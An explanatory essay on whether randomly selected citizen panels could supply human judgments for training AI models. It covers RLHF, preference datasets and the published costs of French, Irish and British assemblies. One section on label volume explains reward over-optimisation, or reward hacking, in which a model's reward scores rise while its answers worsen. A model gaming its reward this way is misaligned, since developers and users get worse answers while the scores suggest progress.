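# Minipublics as a source of AI training signal: cost, sample size and representativeness

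## Minipublics and the human judgments used to train AI

A minipublic is a panel of ordinary people, invited at random, who study a public question, discuss it together and give a collective judgment. Governments have used such panels for advice on abortion law, nuclear reactors, hospital sites and city budgets. AI developers train their models partly on human judgments about which answers are better, and a few have begun asking members of the public how models should behave. A minipublic could supply judgments that people have thought through, but slowly, at considerable expense, and usually from a few dozen people.

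### How a minipublic works

The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the idea in 1970 and developed it in 1989. He imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly selected citizens who would meet by telecommunications, deliberate on one issue for a year or so, and then announce their choices. They could hold hearings and commission research, with help from scholars and administrative staff. According to Grönlund and Setälä in *Deliberative mini-publics*, Dahl wanted random selection to offset the biases that class and education introduce into existing democracies. He meant the minipopulus to work alongside legislatures, not replace them.

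Practitioners built smaller panels. In the early 1970s, Ned Crosby in the United States and Peter Dienel in Germany each developed panels of about two dozen people, and small panels have remained the norm. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found that the median panel in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had 40 members, and that only six panels had more than 800.

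Organisers normally fill the seats in two stages. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes a first mailing of 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to people picked at random. The organisers then hold a second lottery among those who accept, with quotas for gender, age, place of residence and some marker of social position, such as education. If a quarter of the adults in a city are over 65, a panel of 40 keeps ten places for them. Organisers pay members for their time, and good organisers also cover travel and childcare.

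The members then get a briefing of 50 to 200 pages and hear experts, advocates and people whom the issue affects, all of whom get the same speaking time. Members can question these witnesses and ask for others if they think somebody is missing. Discussion alternates between small groups and the full room, and trained facilitators try to keep confident members from dominating quieter ones. At the end, the members draft recommendations and vote on them, and those who lose the vote can often put their view in a minority report. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days, or about 40 hours, for this process.

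Three kinds of minipublic come up most often. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD study that used cases up to 2020.

| Kind | Average members | Average meeting time | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days, over about 11 months | Vote on detailed recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 days, over about 5 weeks | Shorter collective recommendations |
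| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days, in one sitting | Survey, repeated after discussion |

The figure for assemblies comes from only six cases, compared with 115 for juries. Organisers also use the names loosely, and several British "citizens' assemblies" had the size and length of juries.

The deliberative poll differs from other minipublics in that participants write no joint text and need not agree on anything. The political scientist James Fishkin designed it in 1988 to measure what a population would think if it had the chance to learn about an issue and discuss it. Participants fill in a questionnaire, read balanced material, question experts, talk in small groups and fill in the questionnaire again. They answer privately, which limits the group pressure that Fishkin worried about. The drawback is that a poll collects opinions only on the questions its designers thought to ask, whereas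 an assembly can make a proposal that nobody had put to it.

### How human judgment enters training

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. This training does not determine which of many fluent replies the model should give to a request, and developers settle much of that with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads a prompt and a model's two answers to it, then picks the better one. Each choice is called a label, and a large collection of them is called preference data.

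People cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer during training, so developers use the labels to build a substitute judge. This is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Many developers link scores to choices through a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

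P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the score gap that fits is about 0.4, and if 90 do, it is about 2.2. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the whole set of labels as closely as possible.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its original version, to keep it from exploiting flaws in the scores.

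A reward model trained on a panel's views needs examples from a wide range of cases, because it has to score answers to prompts that no one labelled. Each label records which answer a person chose but not why. When people split 60 to 40, the formula turns their disagreement into a small preference for the majority's answer, whatever their reasons.

Written principles can replace many of the labels. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model compares answers using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replace a person's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but cannot inspect crowdworkers' choices.

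### One request, labelled quickly and discussed at length

Suppose a user writes that her mother is dying and has left the house to a brother, and asks for help persuading her mother to change the will. The model produces two answers. In answer A, it drafts a warm and effective letter. In answer B, it declines and suggests a family conversation with a solicitor present.

A crowdworker reads both, picks one and moves on to the next item. If six out of ten crowdworkers pick B, their labels amount to a score gap of about 0.4 in B's favour. One of the six may have feared for a frail woman under pressure, while another found the letter too sentimental. Among the other four, one may have pictured a daughter who nursed her mother for years and was left out by mistake, and another may believe that a chatbot should do what its user asks. The reward model receives none of these reasons.

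A panel would consider the same request after a briefing. A probate lawyer could explain undue influence, the doctrine that lets a court set aside a will if someone obtained it by pressure. A hospice nurse could describe how tired and suggestible people become near death. In the small groups, a member who leaned towards A might sit next to someone who had watched an aunt give in to a persistent nephew. The panel could settle on an approach that neither answer takes: helping the user say honestly how she feels, leaving out guilt and urgency, and suggesting that the mother consult her own lawyer. It might add a condition, such as refusing if the user mentions that her mother is confused.

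It might also split six to four again, only with better arguments on each side.

A real data set has the same problem as this invented case. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) showed people contested prompts and asked them to rate criteria for a good answer. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favoured both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A model will struggle to satisfy both, and no participant had to decide which should take priority. The researchers then used language models and human review to cut the list to four compatible criteria, which included neither of these. A panel would have had to settle the conflict through discussion, or at least record that it could not.

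Grönlund and Setälä report two main findings from studies of minipublics, that participants learn about the issue and that their opinions change. There is also evidence that participants come to understand why others disagree with them. A change of opinion is not always an improvement, because it can come from a domineering participant as well as from a good argument. Spada and Peixoto point to an equally large literature on how badly designed group decisions go wrong. Minipublics use facilitators and balanced witnesses to reduce this risk. The examples in the minipublics literature are also mostly matters of public policy, such as climate or energy, so it is unclear whether discussion helps as much when people judge a chatbot's reply to one anxious daughter.

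A panel that meets for DemocracyNext's 40 hours, spends half of them on learning and takes two hours over each request gets through ten requests. If the panel has 40 members, it doesn't produce 40 separate labels for each request, because the members have influenced one another. It produces something closer to one judgment per request, with reasons attached.

### Surveys, voting platforms and panels

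In an ordinary survey, people answer the same questions separately, usually with no preparation. Escobar and Elstub, in *Forms of Mini-Publics*, note the common criticism that this captures uninformed opinion from people who may never have considered the issue. A voting platform such as Polis is partway between a survey and a panel. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, so they see other people's ideas and can help set the agenda. Unlike a panel, though, such a platform has no programme of witnesses to hear before voting and no discussion in which people have to answer objections.

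The best-known attempts to bring public judgment into AI models were surveys and voting exercises with about a thousand people each. They involved little or no discussion, so they are similar to minipublics but not full examples, even where their organisers used the language of deliberation.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) worked with Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matched the group to the population on age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. On a modified version of Polis, the participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a model on them. They call Polis a platform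 for "online deliberation", and participants could read what others had written, but casting a few dozen votes on one-line statements involves far less deliberation than meeting in person for four days. In discussing limitations, Huang and colleagues recommend more time for deliberation in communities that have had little contact with AI.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) involved even less exchange between participants. About a thousand people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each one and explained their choices. These explanations make the data much richer than bare labels. But participants could not respond to each other, because nobody saw the criteria that others had written, according to Hitzig and colleagues, who worked with data from the same study. OpenAI lists among the study's limitations that people judged each behaviour without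 weighing it against competing principles, and says that better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation.

The name of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* programme can mislead readers who know the Irish or French citizens' assemblies, which were quite different. The programme includes the Anthropic exercise and an earlier pilot with OpenAI. The pilot asked Americans which risks of language models worried them most and used online voting tools to rank the answers.

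Full minipublics on AI have been held. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, whose results were compared with those of control groups. Participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers, so the results bear on legislation rather than on how a chatbot should reply. The lab's forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, involved developers more directly. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal took part, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, and the lab has since announced a wider forum for 2026. The organisers want companies to draw on the public's considered views when they develop products, but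 someone would still have to turn those views into labels or principles before a model could learn from them.

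## How much preference data training uses and what it has to cover

Anthropic's HH dataset, an early collection of human preferences from 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English. Only 115 people made them, an average of almost 1,500 each. These counts come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which compares HH with two later datasets. PRISM, from 2024, has far more people (1,500) but far fewer comparisons (27,172). Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wanted many of both, so they built Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. For each comparison, the annotator chose the best of four answers, and in 44% of cases also explained the choice.

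The French government collects preferences from volunteers through its website compar:IA, where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and can vote for the better one. The site opened in October 2024 and had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). About 89% of the data is in French. Visitors don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part but means that nobody knows who the voters are.

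Two much larger collections from 2025 got most of their labels without hiring annotators. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million for training, with language models doing most of the checking.

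| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Who made the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 2022 | 169,352 | 115 annotators |
| PRISM | 2024 | 27,172 | 1,500 annotators |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 | 3,603 annotators in five countries |
| WorldPM | 2025 | About 15 million | Forum users, through votes |
| Skywork's SynPref-40M | 2025 | 40 million, of which 26 million used | Mostly language models |
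| compar:IA | 2026 | Over 250,000 | Visitors to a public website |

HH, PRISM, Community Alignment and compar:IA are published datasets, while the WorldPM and Skywork teams drew their pairs from public forums and datasets. Companies with popular chatbots probably hold much more preference data, as Termignon and colleagues point out, but outsiders can rarely see it.

### What more labels buy

A reward model trained on very few labels can hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they planned, so they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the public. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They treated the gold model's score for an answer as its true quality.

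With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data. Four times as many fresh labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels made no difference. A developer therefore can't make up for a panel producing few labels by training on them repeatedly.

Having few labels also makes it dangerous to optimise a language model hard against the reward model. If the reward model has learned from a handful of cases like the contested will, and people mostly preferred the answers that mentioned a solicitor, it may give high scores to any answer that mentions one. A language model trained against it will then bring up solicitors even when someone asks for help with a birthday card. Researchers call it over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when the scores rise but the answers get worse.

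Gao and colleagues traced the process with a simple method called best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. As n grows, the gold score first rises and then falls. The curve that fit was

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would have written. The constant α sets how quickly the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce it as optimisation continues. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, after which further optimisation leaves the answers worse than they were at the start. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. More labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no simple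 formula linking α and β to the amount of data.

Random error explains part of the problem. If a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, picking the highest score partly means picking an answer whose error raised its score. When quality and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, only half of any apparent gain is real. Even then, the answers would keep improving, just more slowly than the scores suggest. Since the gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must not fit these assumptions or that something else was also going wrong.

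Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing link to the amount of data. They modelled training as a choice among many possible answers whose quality follows a bell curve, and proved that the average gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because the formula takes the smaller of two quantities, a developer with few labels gains nothing by raising K much above log(pM), and risks over-optimisation.

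The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. If every label is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the ceiling is about 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and about 5.4σ with a million.

Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and recorded the best gold score each could achieve. For the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when the researchers added enough randomness to change a third of the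 labels.

Both studies used a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to test. This matters here because a gold model represents a single set of preferences. Adding random errors to its labels is a poor imitation of a public in which some people want the persuasive letter and others are sure the chatbot should refuse.

### Volume and coverage

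Volume is the number of labels, and coverage is the range of situations a developer can learn about from them. Ten thousand comparisons could involve ten thousand different requests or only one. Coverage enters Aouad and colleagues' formula through p, so a million comparisons of which only a thousandth are relevant to the prompt at hand have the same ceiling as a thousand that are all relevant. Their experiment changed volume and coverage together, because they enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so some of the improvement they credit to volume may be due to coverage.

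Wang and colleagues found surprisingly strong evidence that preference labels on one topic can teach a model a good deal about others. They trained one reward model on 800,000 pairs from across StackExchange and another on votes from its mathematics board alone. On a test built from real users' choices between chatbot answers, the first model agreed with people 62.8% of the time and the second 62.9%. On four other benchmarks, the models' scores differed by at most 2.5 points, and the mathematics model scored higher on one of them.

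The preference that carries over is probably for answers that are correct, complete and to the point, which mathematicians and nearly everyone else reward. The rest of the WorldPM study fits this reading. As the researchers scaled up to 15 million pairs, their reward models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also got better at recognising correct solutions. Tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because some of those tests favour longer or richer answers and their models became more neutral about style as they grew. Still, it is hard to see how any number of votes on geometry proofs could settle whether a daughter should get help putting pressure on her dying mother. Votes on mathematics seem to improve a model's judgement of the general quality of answers, but they may well not improve its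 judgement on questions of values.

Labels also can't reveal a preference for an answer that nobody was offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the first group's preference never shows up in the data, however many people vote.

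The researchers surveyed 15,000 people across the five countries, asking them to choose between prepared answers that expressed different values, such as tradition or individual freedom. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered so tightly around secular and individualist values that they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Sets of four ordinary answers included a traditional one just 15% of the time. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

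When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary candidate answers to steer models towards a particular set of values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With deliberately varied answers, they won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. A language model picked the preferred answers, so the results show what models could learn from the data, not which values people would choose. If the candidate answers are too similar, a panel can write its own.

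Language is another dimension of coverage, but a dataset can include many languages and still contain little about how their speakers live. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items of training and conversation data for cultural content, from festivals to social norms. They found it in 65% of a web collection used for the first stage of training, 24% of conversations that users had shared, 18% of a well-known preference dataset and less than 1% of a dataset for teaching reasoning.

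The drop looks steeper than it is because Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents in the web collection but only the prompts in later datasets, and a long document is more likely to include something cultural. Their human checkers also disagreed quite often about what counted as cultural. The difference in what was tagged doesn't affect the comparison between preference data and shared conversations, which still shows a gap. Adding languages brought in more places but didn't raise the overall share of cultural content. That share was much higher in datasets written by ordinary people around the world. In the Aya Dataset, which a multilingual community of volunteers built, it was 68%.

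A dataset can cover a language without covering the range of people who use it. For example, a French-language dataset can come mostly from French students. compar:IA has been popular in schools and universities, and science and education make up nearly a third of its topic labels. Community Alignment includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity for each of its countries, but these contain 2,215 people in total, or about 440 per country.

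Preference data also has to cover situations that a single reply doesn't capture. Annotators for Community Alignment rated conversations of two to four turns, which are too short to show whether a chatbot has slowly become flattering over a hundred messages or has encouraged someone to stop seeing friends. Agents add another difficulty because they take actions. People may agree that a letter to a dying mother is well written but disagree about whether an agent should send it without checking first. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, agents should keep irreversible actions to a minimum and avoid unpleasant surprises while still finishing the task quickly. Labels on chat replies provide little guidance on how to balance these goals.

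The cases that preference data has to cover keep changing. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), real use contains unusual cases that appear only at scale, and no training process can include them all. OpenAI has added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18 as its products have changed, and it tries to write the Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models do. An average citizens' assembly takes 11 months to report, so if it is asked about a new kind of product, people may be using something else by the time it finishes.

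### How much of this has to come from people

A good reward model needs fewer labels than the large totals suggest. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on a preliminary version of their data. After about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the total, it already outperformed the best previous open model, which was almost nine times its size. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their small starting dataset did not improve results.

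They also compared filtering by language models with filtering by people, using a batch of new pairs and the same initial model. Filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points.

The gain depended heavily on how the annotators worked. Annotators who saw only a conversation and two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also received notes on what a good answer to that request should do, the gain was 1.1 points. It reached 3.2 points under a full protocol, in which they looked up facts and used other tools before deciding. This gives some support to the idea that people give better labels when they are better informed. However, the annotators didn't discuss cases as a panel would, and many of the benchmarks have correct answers, so it is unclear whether the same is true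 of judgments about values.

A small human dataset is also more useful when the reward model has already learned the basics from other data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on forum votes on three sets of human preferences, with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The earlier training helped most when human data was scarce, and some scores rose by more than 10%. A developer could do the same with a panel, using cheap data to teach general quality and the panel's judgments to teach what that data lacks. Even 7,000 comparisons is a lot for a panel that gets through ten requests in 40 hours.

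Models supplied most of the labels in Skywork's collection, the largest in the table above. Liu and colleagues sent every pair that originally had a human label to the first stage of their process, which produced about a million pairs with a mixture of human and model labels. No person labelled anything in the second stage, so at least 96% of the 26 million pairs used for training had no human label. This share is for one collection built from public sources, and the private data of companies with popular chatbots may differ.

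Human judgment still influenced those pairs indirectly. Before a language model decided a doubtful case, it received similar cases that people had already decided. In the ablation, language models did 0.9 points better with these examples than without them. This arrangement is less reassuring for contested questions, because Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to write answers from a narrow range of values. Models may well choose between answers in the same way, and a few human examples might not be enough to correct this.

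Nobody seems to have directly measured how many requests depend on contested values, but the topics on compar:IA give a rough idea. Politics and government account for 6.4% of topic labels, and society, social issues and human rights for another 6.9%. Both figures include many factual questions, such as how a bill becomes law. They also miss some requests that do involve contested values, such as the one about the mother's will, which would fall under law or daily life. Zhang and colleagues found deep differences even over prompts about everyday matters like travel and writing help, though they had prepared the answers to bring out those differences, which a normal pair of chatbot replies might not do. If compar:IA's votes follow the same split as its topics, these two categories alone would contain over 30,000 votes.

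The rest often doesn't need people. For example, a program can check whether code runs. OpenAI similarly accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where success is objective, but not where people have to trade one value against another. A more capable model might predict better than any crowdworker how the mother's lawyer would react to the letter, but that prediction wouldn't determine how much weight to give the daughter's wishes against her mother's peace of mind.

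People still have to do that weighing, supply the answers that models don't generate, and provide enough fresh labels to catch errors in the models' own labels. This is a much smaller job than labelling 26 million pairs, but it is the hardest part to do quickly. The sample of contested requests that Hitzig and colleagues put together for CoVal alone contains 986 prompts.

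## What a panel costs and how many judgments it yields

At ten requests per panel, the 986 contested prompts in CoVal would take 99 panels. A panel can work faster than that or split into groups that take different cases, but it still costs money. Public bodies have published enough of their accounts to estimate roughly what a panel costs.

### Where the money goes

The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members began meeting in October 2019, has one of the most detailed budgets. The government gave these figures in 2023 in reply to *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a question about the convention's cost from the deputy Charles Sitzenstuhl.

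| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | €2,091,582 | 36% |
| Logistics, such as cleaning, installation and insurance | €852,702 | 15% |
| Temporary staff and staff allowances | €837,815 | 14% |
| Members' food, lodging and travel | €814,288 | 14% |
| Communication | €499,672 | 9% |
| Payment to members | €489,220 | 8% |
| Selecting members by lot | €282,423 | 5% |

The items add up to €5,867,702, about €107,000 less than the total in the same answer. The answer has no separate line for expert witnesses, childcare or evaluation, so these either came under other headings or cost the organisers nothing.

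Paying the members was a small part of the expense. They received €86.04 a day, the rate for French jurors, and those who missed work could claim another €10.03 an hour. If the members had served for free, the convention would still have cost more than €5.3 million.

The costs of selecting and paying members, and of their food, lodging and travel, rise with each extra member, and together they came to about €10,600 per member. Facilitation costs rise in steps, because each new small group needs someone to run it. Communication, temporary staff and much of the logistics would cost nearly the same for a somewhat larger panel. If another 150 members had doubled the facilitation bill and the costs that rise with each member, and left the rest unchanged, the total would have risen by 63% and the cost per member would have fallen from about €39,100 to €31,800.

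Facilitation took a lot of labour at France's next convention, on end-of-life care. In *Rapport d'information sur l'activité du Conseil économique social et environnemental (CESE)*, the senator Christian Bilhac (2023) examined the accounts of the CESE, the advisory council that ran both conventions. Each session had 20 facilitators for 185 members, three people who turned the discussions into diagrams, and four coaches who helped members when they were struggling. Outside firms received €1.4 million for this work, 30% of the budget. The council saved €0.3 million by using five of its own employees as facilitators. Most panels on AI could do without the coaches, though one on how chatbots should talk about suicide might need them.

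Travel costs depend partly on luck. The French railway company paid 75% of the fares for the climate convention because the subject was related to its business. It made no such offer for the end-of-life convention, and the bill for food, lodging and travel rose by €0.68 million to €1.5 million.

The cost of recruitment depends on how much searching the organisers have to do. The climate convention spent about €1,900 per member. The end-of-life convention spent almost the same, and its polling firm drew 100,000 mobile numbers at random and had callers work through them for five weeks. A climate convention in the Grenoble area also had 150 members but spent only about €40,000 on selection, or €270 each. Climate Assembly UK, which advised on how Britain could reach net-zero emissions, posted 30,000 letters to fill 108 places. At 278 letters per place, each extra pound per letter would add £278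 to the cost of a member.

A panel that meets online has no hotel bill, but it still needs support staff. The Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate and ecology with 98 members from around the world, met online for 68 hours in late 2021 with a support team of more than 50 people. The *Global Assembly Evaluation Report* (Curato and colleagues, 2023) says that local organisations also handled recruitment, internet access, transport, payment and live translation for members. Translation added expense and took up discussion time, because speakers had to pause for the translators. Bilhac reports an estimated cost of €1.85 million for an online panel that the German parliament initiated in 2020, which is more than several in-person assemblies cost.

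Software may be able to take over some of this work, but it was unreliable in some languages. In one of ten experiments in public input to AI that OpenAI funded, the team reported that it had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog and other Filipino languages with speech-recognition tools (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). A developer that wants a panel to represent users in many countries should expect to pay for people who speak those users' languages.

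### What real panels have cost

Bilhac found that French conventions cost far more than those elsewhere in Europe. He puts the Irish assembly of 2016–2018, which dealt with five subjects, at a quarter of the cost of the French climate convention. But according to an Irish parliamentary record, *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (Oireachtas, 2025), the assembly cost €2,049,099, about a third of the French convention's cost. Bilhac probably left out staff pay, since his figure is much closer to the €1.39 million that remains without it.

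Published costs can leave out staff pay, which can be a large expense. It made up half of the €1.5 million that Ireland spent on its assembly on gender equality. The French government's list of costs for the climate convention includes temporary contracts and allowances but has no line for the ordinary salaries of the 50 or so council employees who also worked on it. About 100 employees, two-thirds of the council's staff, worked on the end-of-life convention. The true French costs may therefore be higher than the published ones. A report from the Assemblée nationale says its finance committee has recommended that the council publish its accounts.

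The table below compares five panels. The last column is based on estimates of ten hours for each weekend in Britain and Grenoble and 16 hours for each session of the French national conventions. The end-of-life sessions ran from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon, and the climate sessions are assumed to have been equally long.

| Panel | Members | Total cost | Cost per member | Cost per member-hour |
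|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenoble climate convention | 150 | about €500,000 | €3,300 | €67 |
| Climate Assembly UK | 108 | £520,000 | £4,800 | £80 |
| Citizens' Assembly of Scotland | 100 | £938,000 | £9,400 | £117 |
| French end-of-life convention | 185 | €4.7 million | €25,400 | €176 |
| French climate convention | 150 | €5.97 million | €39,800 | €356 |

The figure for Climate Assembly UK is the sum of the contributions listed in its *Budget*: £120,000 from the House of Commons and £200,000 from each of two foundations. Its members met over six weekends, three of them online. Involve, a British charity that runs such panels, gives a similar range in *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* It quotes £150,000 to £750,000 for assemblies of 50 to 250 people, or £3,000 a head if the smallest assembly costs the least and the largest the most. Ireland's gender equality assembly cost about €15,200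 for each of the 99 members listed in the Citizens' Assembly's *Procurement and Costs*, which puts it between the British and French national panels.

Size and hours explain only part of these differences. Grenoble's members lived near the meetings, and 30 volunteers from the local authority's staff helped the professional facilitators. Jane Suiter, a political scientist who has helped organise assemblies in Ireland, told the end-of-life convention that the French approach was too complicated. Bilhac quotes her warning that contractors sell elaborate designs to make themselves indispensable. Ireland's constitutional convention of 2012–2014 spent only €31,829 of its €1,366,688 on consultants, according to the Oireachtas (2022), though it may have paid for facilitation under another heading.

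Budgets made in advance can be badly wrong. The French council had planned to spend €3.05 million on the end-of-life convention and went over by 54%. The pandemic forced the Scottish assembly's last four weekends online, so it cost £432,000 less than planned, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*. The Herald reported a cost of more than £10,000 "per opinion", apparently using the original budget.

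France is about to hold another convention, on public finances, with 150 members meeting from autumn 2026, according to the CESE (2026). It would cost about €3.8 million at the same cost per member as the end-of-life convention. Bilhac advised the council to hold five or six sessions instead of nine and to move some online.

### How many cases a panel can decide

A panel of 100 people might meet for 30 hours and spend half of that time learning, which leaves 15 hours for discussion. If it works in ten groups of ten and each group takes 20 minutes to decide a case, each group can decide 45 cases. The panel as a whole then decides 45 cases if all the groups take the same ones, with 100 people judging each, or 450 if every group takes different ones, with only ten people judging each.

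More generally, the number of cases is

N = (m / k) × H(1 − s) × (60 / t) / r.

Here m is the number of members, k the size of a group, H the total hours, s the share of time spent learning, t the minutes per case, and r the number of groups that consider each case. If three groups consider each case, this panel would decide 150 cases.

If the panel costs £520,000, as Climate Assembly UK did, each case costs about £11,600 when all the groups decide it and £1,160 when only one does. Climate Assembly UK probably met for about twice as long as this panel, so the same budget might buy twice as many decisions. The French end-of-life convention cost much more, but it also had more members and far more time. With 18 groups and about 144 hours, it could have decided 216 cases with every group deciding each one, at about €21,800 per case, or nearly 3,900 with one group per case, at about €1,200.

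Both ways of dividing up the cases cost the same per person. If every member votes on each case that their group discusses, the panel casts 4,500 votes, at about £116 each. The developer can collect 100 votes on each of a few cases or ten on each of many. Members of a group influence one another, so ten votes from one group carry less information than ten independent votes.

Twenty minutes is also very short, since it gives each person in a group of ten at most two minutes to speak, less any time spent reading the request and the answers. That may be enough for a case that resembles the previous one, but hardly for one as difficult as the mother's will. At two hours a case, the same panel would decide seven cases if its groups worked together, at a cost of about £74,000 each, or 70 if they worked separately, at about £7,400 each.

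The learning phase also limits the range of cases a panel can judge. A probate lawyer can explain the law to the whole panel in an hour, but no organiser could find a suitable witness for each of 450 unrelated requests. To work at the faster pace, the organisers would have to pick cases that share a briefing, such as requests involving pressure on an elderly relative. The panel would then produce 450 judgments on one theme, which would help show where people draw the line but would not cover most other themes.

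A deliberative poll can collect far more answers. If 200 participants each answer 50 questions in the final questionnaire, the organisers have 10,000 answers after a single weekend. But the participants will have discussed only some of those questions in depth. Their answers to the rest may be first reactions, which an ordinary survey could collect for much less money.

### What other labels cost

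The price of an ordinary label depends mainly on who makes it and how long it takes. A crowdworker who earns £12 an hour and spends three minutes on each comparison costs 60p per label. An expert who charges £100 an hour and takes 15 minutes costs £25. These rates are illustrative, and checking the work or paying an agency could easily double the cost per label.

Labels from a language model are far cheaper. Companies charge for models by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. If a model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 to explain its choice, at £4 per million tokens read and £20 per million written, the label costs 1.4p.

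| Judgment | How the cost arises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label | 2,300 tokens at the rates above | 1.4p |
| Crowdworker's label | 3 minutes at £12 an hour | 60p |
| Expert's label | 15 minutes at £100 an hour | £25 |
| Panel member's vote | £520,000 for 4,500 votes | £116 |
| Decision by one group of ten | £520,000 for 450 cases | £1,160 |
| Decision by the full panel | £520,000 for 45 cases | £11,600 |

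On these assumptions, a panel member's vote costs nearly 200 times as much as a crowdworker's label and more than 8,000 times as much as a model's. Even if crowd labels cost five times as much as assumed and the panel half as much, a panel vote would still cost almost 20 times as much as a crowd label.

Panels would be a very poor way to produce labels in bulk. Having a group of ten decide each of Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons would take 519 panels with more than 50,000 members in total and cost about £270 million.

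### What a deliberated judgment is worth

A crowdworker's choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information. A panel can add reasons, conditions and new answers to each decision, so dividing its budget by the number of decisions leaves out part of what it produces.

Whether the panel's judgments are worth paying for depends on how the developer uses them. If the panel's view of the mother's will affects only that one conversation, £11,600 is far too much to pay. But if the developer uses that view to decide how a model handles pressure on vulnerable relatives, it could affect a great many conversations.

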